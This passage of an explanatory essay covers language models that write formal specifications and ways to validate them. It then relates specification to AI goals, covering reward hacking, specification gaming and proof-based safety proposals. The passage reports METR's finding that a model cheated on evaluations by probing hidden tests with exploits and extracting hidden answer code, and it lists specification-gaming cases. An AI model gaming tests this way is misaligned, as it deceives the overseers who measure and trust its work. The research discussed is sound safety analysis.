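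In *Natural Synthesis*, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro translated descriptions of 57 demanding hardware specifications. On average over three runs, 12.7 of the translations still had syntax errors after three attempts. The checker proved 9.3 equivalent to the reference and 8.7 not equivalent, and it ran out of time on the other 26.3.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-4o, an older model. When the prompt included five examples, 78 per cent of its LTL formulas had valid syntax, but only 15 per cent were semantically equivalent to the expected ones. The model's main error was inventing signals or using names that did not match the context. Neither evaluation covers GR(1), the form used for the Lego forklift.

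In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues tested 30 models on TLA+, a language in which engineers describe distributed systems before building them. For 26 test cases, the models received the English comments from existing specifications. With the best of four prompting methods, 25 open-weight models produced valid syntax in 25 per cent of 650 runs, and 9 per cent also passed a model checker. The other three methods scored zero on the model checker because of errors such as missing files, so those scores don't measure the models' ability.

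The 9 per cent is an average over many small models, and the best one passed in 54 per cent of its runs. But passing means only that the specification satisfies the properties it was checked against, so it could still describe a different system from the one in the comments.

Specifications of ordinary programs, which take an input and return an output, are easier to test. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, gave six models an English description and a working program for each of 164 small problems. The models had to write specifications for Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A specification passed if a language model could prove that the specification accepted every known correct output but could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones.

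The best generator, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote syntactically valid specifications for 78 per cent of the problems and specifications that passed all the tests for 28 per cent. Some of the others may still have been correct, since even specifications written by experts passed the tests for correct outputs only 30 per cent of the time, because the model often failed to find the proofs. The tests for wrong outputs eliminated no specification that had passed the other tests. They may have missed some weak specifications, since the researchers looked for a proof only if a model first judged that the specification accepted the wrong output.

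### Why studies seldom measure intent

Many benchmarks have no user whose intent a formula could match. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) generated the formulas first and then turned each operator into an English phrase, such as "always φ holds", with some paraphrasing afterwards. *Natural Synthesis* also wrote its descriptions from existing formal specifications. In both cases, the questions that make real requirements hard to formalise had therefore been settled before the descriptions were written.

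Even agreement with a reference can be hard to measure. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) studies translation into a logic about what groups of agents can achieve. A correct translation may name the agents or signals differently from the reference, which leaves a tool no shared model on which to compare the two formulas. The study therefore used language models as judges and compared their verdicts with experts' verdicts. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) instead tests formulas on example runs, which can expose a mistake but cannot prove that two formulas are equivalent.

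A formula that differs from the reference can be a reasonable reading of ambiguous English, and the reference can be wrong. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for finding the common elements of two lists. It requires every element of the result to appear in both lists, without repetition. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct.

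### Which half of the work language models have automated

*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, March 2026) compared language models with a symbolic synthesis tool, ltlsynt, on 433 realizable LTL specifications. ltlsynt solved 396. GPT-5 solved 229 when it could write its controllers in the more convenient of two languages, and Qwen, a smaller model, solved 50. On the problems they solved, ltlsynt took 4.6 seconds on average and GPT-5 took 107. However, GPT-5 had only one attempt at each problem and received no feedback.

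*Natural Synthesis* reversed the result two months later with newer models, more computation for reasoning, and feedback. GPT-5.5 wrote a circuit in Verilog, and a model checker returned a counterexample if the circuit was wrong. If the specification was unrealizable, GPT-5.5 had to write a counter-strategy, which the checker also verified. It solved 1,392 of 1,586 problems on the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of feedback. The best symbolic tool had solved 1,297 in the 2025 synthesis competition.

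Both comparisons start from a formal specification, so they concern the part of the work that synthesis tools had already automated. Egolf and Tripakis (2026), in *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance*, also assume that a formal specification exists and do not address how to obtain one. On 32 problems that required synthesizing recursive programs, their combination of a language model and symbolic search solved 30, while the search alone solved 22 and the model alone solved none.

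A circuit generated by a language model is not correct by construction, so a model checker has to verify it against the specification.

If a model also writes the specification, the circuit can be verified and still be wrong. In *Natural Synthesis*, an average of 33.7 of the 57 circuits satisfied the specification the model generated, but only 25.7 also satisfied the reference specification. One would expect to find circuits that provably satisfy the wrong formula among the other eight, although the checker may have timed out on some of them.

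### The regress of validation

The main objection to generating specifications is that somebody has to validate them. If a second model validates them, somebody has to validate that model's judgement, and so on. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* that translating intent into a formal specification "only relocates the trust problem".

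Some systems use one model to check another. In *NeuroSTAR* (2026), language models decide whether example runs match the description. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) breaks a description into individual requirements and tests each one. A reference program supplies the expected results, but a language model may have written that program too.

Such checks catch some errors, but models often repeat the same mistake. Dai and colleagues asked a model 30 times to specify a function that returns the largest position at which a list decreases, or −1 if it never does. Only five answers were correct. The most common meaning, shared by eight answers, allowed the result to be either −1 or the correct position for any list, so a program that always returns −1 would satisfy it. A majority vote would have chosen this faulty specification.

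An engineer could recover part of the cross-check that synthesis removes by having a model write a circuit directly from the description and then checking it against the generated formula. If they conflict, at least one of them is wrong. *Natural Synthesis* shows that generating circuits directly is feasible, since the circuits satisfied the reference for 31.7 of the 57 descriptions. But if the model misreads a description in the same way both times, the circuit and the formula will agree even though both are wrong.

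The regress ends when the user makes the judgement herself. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) therefore describes validation as impossible to automate fully. Validation can still become much easier if the user doesn't have to read the formula.

### Choosing between behaviours

One way to do this is to show her a run on which two candidate formulas disagree. Suppose a model translates "client 1 gets the bus when it asks" as both G(r1 → F g1) and r1 → F g1. For finite runs, the shortest example that separates them has two steps:

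| Step | r1 | g1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off |
| 2 | on | off |

The first formula forbids this run because the request at step 2 gets no grant. The second formula covers only a request at step 1, so it allows the run. Whether the user accepts or rejects the run, her answer eliminates one of the formulas.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) explains how to find such runs. The tool first tries all short runs. If none distinguishes the two formulas, it translates each formula into an automaton, runs the two automata side by side, and looks for a run that exactly one accepts. If no such run exists, the formulas are equivalent. Choosing among eight candidates with different meanings would take at most seven questions, or three if each answer eliminated half of the remaining candidates.

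Like *NeuroSTAR*, this method uses LTLf, which describes finite runs. An arbiter runs forever, so some examples of its behavior would have to end in a repeating pattern, such as "and client 1 never gets a grant".

In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) apply distinguishing runs to requirements for safety-critical systems and aim for low-complexity runs, which should be easier for people to judge.

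The best evidence from users concerns ordinary programs. Lahiri reports a study of TiCoder, a tool that looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user which output is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards programs that keep repeated elements. Among the study's 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-generated code rose from 40 to 84 per cent when they used TiCoder.

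The study was small, used short functions and measured judgements about code, so it doesn't show how well people would judge runs of a reactive system. But the method addresses a problem seen in the capture-the-flag experiment, where people usually approved specifications that allowed blue to lose. A distinguishing example shows the user the doubtful behaviour, so she doesn't have to think of it herself.

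It can do this only if the candidates differ. If every candidate leaves out the rule against unrequested grants, no question will be about such a grant. *NeuroSTAR* stops when its candidates are stable and similar enough. Equivalent candidates trivially meet these tests, even if they share a mistake.

### Translating the formula back

A tool can also translate the formula back into English and then into a new formula, and accept the original only if the two formulas are equivalent. Dai and colleagues tested this on HumanEval+, a set of small programming problems. They compared it with their own method, in which a model writes the specification in two artificial languages that differ in structure. The tool accepts a specification only if both versions are equivalent. The table gives the percentage of accepted specifications that passed tests with correct and incorrect outputs:

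| Model | No check | Translating back | Two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18% | 24% | 44% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash, without extended reasoning | 35% | 54% | 68% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash, with extended reasoning | 42% | 71% | 69% |

Both methods helped, but even in the best case, almost three in ten accepted specifications failed. The two-language method also accepted specifications for only 30 per cent of the problems, compared with 65 per cent for translating back. The models were small, so stronger ones might do better.

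Translating a formula into English and back can miss a mistake because it compares the formula only with its own translation. For example, r1 → F g1 becomes "if client 1 asks at the first step, it eventually gets the bus", and an accurate translator turns this back into the same formula. A user who reads the English can notice that it covers only requests made at the first step. But in the capture-the-flag experiment, people judged English specifications no more accurately than formulas, so a long translation may not help much.

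### Testing against wrong programs

A specification can also be too weak to reject wrong behaviour. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier test of GPT-5 in which only 39.5 per cent of the specifications that accepted the correct program also rejected every deliberately altered version.

*SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such alterations to improve specifications. The tool changes a program's behaviour, counts how many altered versions the specification rejects, and has a language model strengthen the specification if too many pass. Its specifications were enough to verify 1,022 of 1,421 properties of open-source programs, compared with 883 for the better of two other methods. However, these specifications describe what existing code does, which may not be what its users wanted, and synthesis starts without any code.

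Lahiri describes a version that needs only examples. It changes the expected output of a test and checks whether the specification rejects the changed output. This method found the weakness in the specification for common elements and other errors that human reviewers had missed.

The same idea could reveal the arbiter's missing rule. Suppose the engineer approves a short run with no requests and no grants, and the tool turns on g1 at one step. Mutual exclusion still holds and no request is waiting, so the specification accepts the altered run. The tool can then prompt her to say whether an unrequested grant is acceptable. Unlike comparing candidate formulas, this works even if every candidate has the same omission. But some alterations are harmless, such as serving client 2 first when both clients send requests at once, so she has to decide which ones matter.

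### What the engineer still has to decide

These methods replace much of the writing with questions about particular behaviours. The engineer still has to answer them, including ones she had not considered. In one of Dai and colleagues' problems, a function checks whether a word or any rotation of it occurs in another word, but the description doesn't cover an empty word. Eight of ten specifications in one artificial language required the answer "false" in that case, while all ten in the other required "true". The disagreement revealed a decision that the models could not make for the user.

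Questions about assumptions can be harder because the answers depend on the world, not on what the engineer wants. For the braking system at Warsaw, a tool might show her a reading with only one shock absorber compressed and ask whether the aircraft is on the ground. That depends on the landing, so either answer may give her an assumption that is sometimes false.

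## Whether the same argument holds for the goals of AI systems

People have to state what they want from an AI system, just as they do for a controller. Developers usually do this with a reward function, which scores the system's behaviour, or with tests it has to pass. Training then searches for behaviour that scores well. As in synthesis, a strong search can settle on anything that meets the stated criterion, even where that criterion differs from what the developers intended.

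### A strong search and a criterion that misses the intent

Three years after Church posed the synthesis problem, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described this danger in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a machine that learns from war games when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if that destroys the country. Similarly, a program that runs a bottle factory for maximum productivity could bankrupt the owner by making bottles that can't be sold. Wiener wrote that when people can't intervene in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

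The computer scientist Stuart Russell traces the problem to the "standard model" of AI. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) explains that this model counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people must supply them and may supply the wrong ones. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who draft contracts, much as Smith did for software in his refrigerator example.

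Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected about 60 cases in which a system satisfied the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. Several resemble faults in synthesis:

| Intended outcome | What the system did | Similar fault in synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Stack a red block on a blue one, with a reward for the height of the red block's bottom face | flipped the red block over | missing guarantee |
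| Finish a boat race quickly, with a reward for hitting green blocks on the way | went in circles, hitting the same blocks | badly chosen weights |
| Walk in a simulator | hooked its legs together and slid | false assumption about the environment |
| Grasp an object, with a reward based on human judgements | hovered between the camera and the object | signal that doesn't match the world |

A faulty formula permits degenerate controllers without necessarily favouring them, but a faulty reward function can favour them, because a learning system searches for a higher score. The boat, for example, scored more by circling than by racing. Krakovna and colleagues note that a weaker algorithm might not find such a solution, so specifying the task correctly can become more important as algorithms improve.

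### A measurement that depends on what counts as success

A recent evaluation shows how much can depend on the criterion. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

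| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the highest figure at nearly seven working weeks, about 24 times the lowest. METR says a model is cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

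METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it believes the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The tests stand in for the task here, as a specification stands in for the intent. But the comparison with synthesis is only partly right, because the instructions had prohibited some of the strategies that METR counts as cheating. Unlike a synthesised controller, which can't break a rule in its specification while the assumptions hold, a trained model can break a correctly written rule.

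### When an incomplete objective makes things worse

Two research groups have proved theorems about objectives that leave something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world in which people value several attributes, such as wealth or safety, but the system's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all rise together, and the system keeps improving its objective indefinitely.

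If the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise an included one.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue A, engagement quality B, diversity C and community well-being D. Utility, meaning the total value to people, is A + B + C + D, and the resource limit is A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Suppose the objective is A + B, no attribute can fall below zero, and the system passes through these states:

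| | A | B | C | D | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective improves throughout, but utility rises and then falls below its starting value. A designer who evaluated the system halfway would conclude that the objective was good.

The main theorem states when the loss can be arbitrarily large. It has two conditions:

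- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

If the first condition holds, optimising the incomplete objective eventually brings utility down to any given level or lower, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the example, the loss is limited because no attribute can fall below zero.

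Competition for resources makes an omission from the specification worse than it usually is in synthesis. A synthesised controller usually gains nothing by breaking a rule the engineer left out, but the system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gains by sacrificing whatever its objective omits.

They also examine two remedies. The first is to have the system keep constant every attribute that the objective omits, so that a suitable objective improves only when utility does. But it is hard to make a system protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is to revise the objective at regular intervals so that it includes the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources, the world changes slowly enough for people to respond, and people remain able to change the objective. Engineers similarly revise specifications after simulating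 a controller, but they can do so before installing it.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy, an objective that stands in for the true one. A proxy is hackable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another while the true objective ranks them the other way round. If a proxy is unhackable, raising its score can never make the true result worse.

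Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. This changes if the robot can act at random:

| Policy | Proxy score | True score |
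|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the attic nine times in ten and always clean the kitchen | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If a set of policies includes every small variation on some policy, as the set of all randomised policies does, then an unhackable proxy must rank the policies in that set exactly as the true objective does, unless one of the two gives every policy the same score. Restricting the set to policies that score almost as well as possible doesn't help, because the smaller set still includes every small variation on some policy.

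If at least two policies in a finite set differ in how often they take each action in each state, there is always an unhackable proxy for that set that differs from the true objective and isn't constant. But this theorem doesn't show that the proxy is easier to write than the true objective.

These results don't show that every partial goal leads to harm. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies wrongly, including policies that training would never reach, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a more practical definition. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. *Repairing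 Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, correcting a proxy with feedback prevents hacking in this sense.

Skalse and colleagues' theorem is also less of a problem for synthesis. An engineer needs a formula that every unacceptable controller fails, even if some acceptable ones fail it too. The formula doesn't have to rank every controller as she would. For example, if she wants each request to get a grant eventually and her formula requires one within two steps, every controller that satisfies the formula does what she wants. She can therefore err on the strict side, as long as the specification stays realizable.

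### The dispute over proving AI systems safe

Some researchers want guarantees for AI systems like those that formal methods provide for controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components:

- A world model describes the AI system's environment and how the system could affect it.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

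The world model corresponds to the assumptions in synthesis, and the safety specification to the guarantees. The verifier may provide a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The world model should cover all future effects that matter to the specification, overestimating them where feasible, but it doesn't have to be complete.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson expects AI to help with the proofs but argues that many of the greatest challenges arise earlier, "around modeling and specification". For example, engineers formally verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. About half of these missions have failed, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

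Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would be much harder. Dickson argues that it would require simulating the effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation is hard even to specify, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context. A valid proof about a DNA synthesiser also doesn't show that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof.

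Defenders reply that Dickson criticises a stronger claim than the proposal makes. Martinez Suñe points out that a safety specification can limit the probability of harm without requiring a zero failure rate. A commenter on Dickson's essay adds that nobody has to simulate a human body to prove that a machine can't produce certain pathogens.

Both replies make the task easier, but a probability limit is only as reliable as the world model behind it. A list of forbidden pathogens replaces the vague word "harm" with something a machine can check, but it doesn't cover a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed. This is under-specification again, although experts can inspect and extend the list.

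Other requirements are hard to reduce to a list. One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, asked how anybody would specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the biological models would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider this a substitute for other work on AI safety.

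*Provably Safe AI*, a talk by a supporter of proof-based safety, goes further and calls for a ban on artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds. It describes an experiment in which a tool extracted a Python program for addition from a trained neural network, and the researchers proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. The experiment is progress with proofs, but it avoids the difficulty Dickson considers greatest, because everybody agrees on what addition is.

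The British research agency ARIA funds one such programme, Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. One part would build a language for world models and specifications, a second would use advanced AI to help experts write the models, and a third would apply the results.

The main phase of the second part was due to run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. In late 2025, ARIA moved away from its original plan for that part and expanded the first. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that it then shifted the main focus of the applications to cybersecurity. The programme was still accepting applications for funding in 2026.

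ARIA (2025) said that it needed results sooner because it expected AI to change society faster, and that work on information technology gives quicker feedback. Both reasons concern speed, so the change does not show that ARIA accepts Dickson's argument. But it does move the programme towards software, where the signals already have exact definitions.

### Where the analogy fails

A synthesis tool guarantees that its controller satisfies the specification, but training an AI system gives no such guarantee. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right objective, and inner alignment is the problem of making the system's behaviour match a well-specified objective.

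*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) separates similar problems in small simulated worlds. Each world has a performance function, hidden from the learning system, that measures what the designers want. The fault is in the specification if the reward differs from this function, and elsewhere if the two agree but the system still performs badly.

Outside such tests, developers have no complete record of what they intended to compare with the reward. When the Lego forklift stopped forever at a station, Maoz and Ringert could look for the cause in the specification, because the controller provably satisfied it. If a trained model misbehaves, the reward may be wrong, or the model may have learned something other than what the reward was meant to teach. A better specification can solve only the first problem. The claim that difficulty moves into the specification therefore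 fits AI training less well than synthesis, because much of the difficulty of making the system meet its specification remains.

Imperfect training can help, because a system that optimises a faulty reward poorly may never find the unwanted solution. But developers can't rely on this. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy score kept rising.

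Goals for AI systems also lack an agreed vocabulary. An engineer can write the arbiter's requirements in terms of r1, r2, g1 and g2, but no standard signal turns on when a system causes harm. Any signal she chooses may fail to match the world, as the shock absorber signal did at Warsaw. Developers can avoid writing a definition by training a reward model on people's judgements of examples, since people often find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to specify it. But people judging from a camera image can be wrong about what happened, as with the robot that only appeared to grasp an object.

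An AI system may even change the standard people judge it by. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system meant to satisfy its users' preferences. It could earn a high reward by giving good directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach. In synthesis, the formula is fixed before the controller runs, although the controller may still be able to make an assumption false.

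Finally, developers cannot tell from training alone that a goal is impossible. Suppose they train the two-client arbiter with immediate grants and award one point for every step in which it obeys all the rules. If both clients make requests at once in 10 per cent of steps, no arbiter can average more than 0.9 points per step. A trained arbiter that scores 0.9 may therefore be as good as possible. But the developers would see the same score if the specification were realizable and the arbiter made a mistake in one step out of ten, and more training would help only in that second case. A realizability check would distinguish the two cases.
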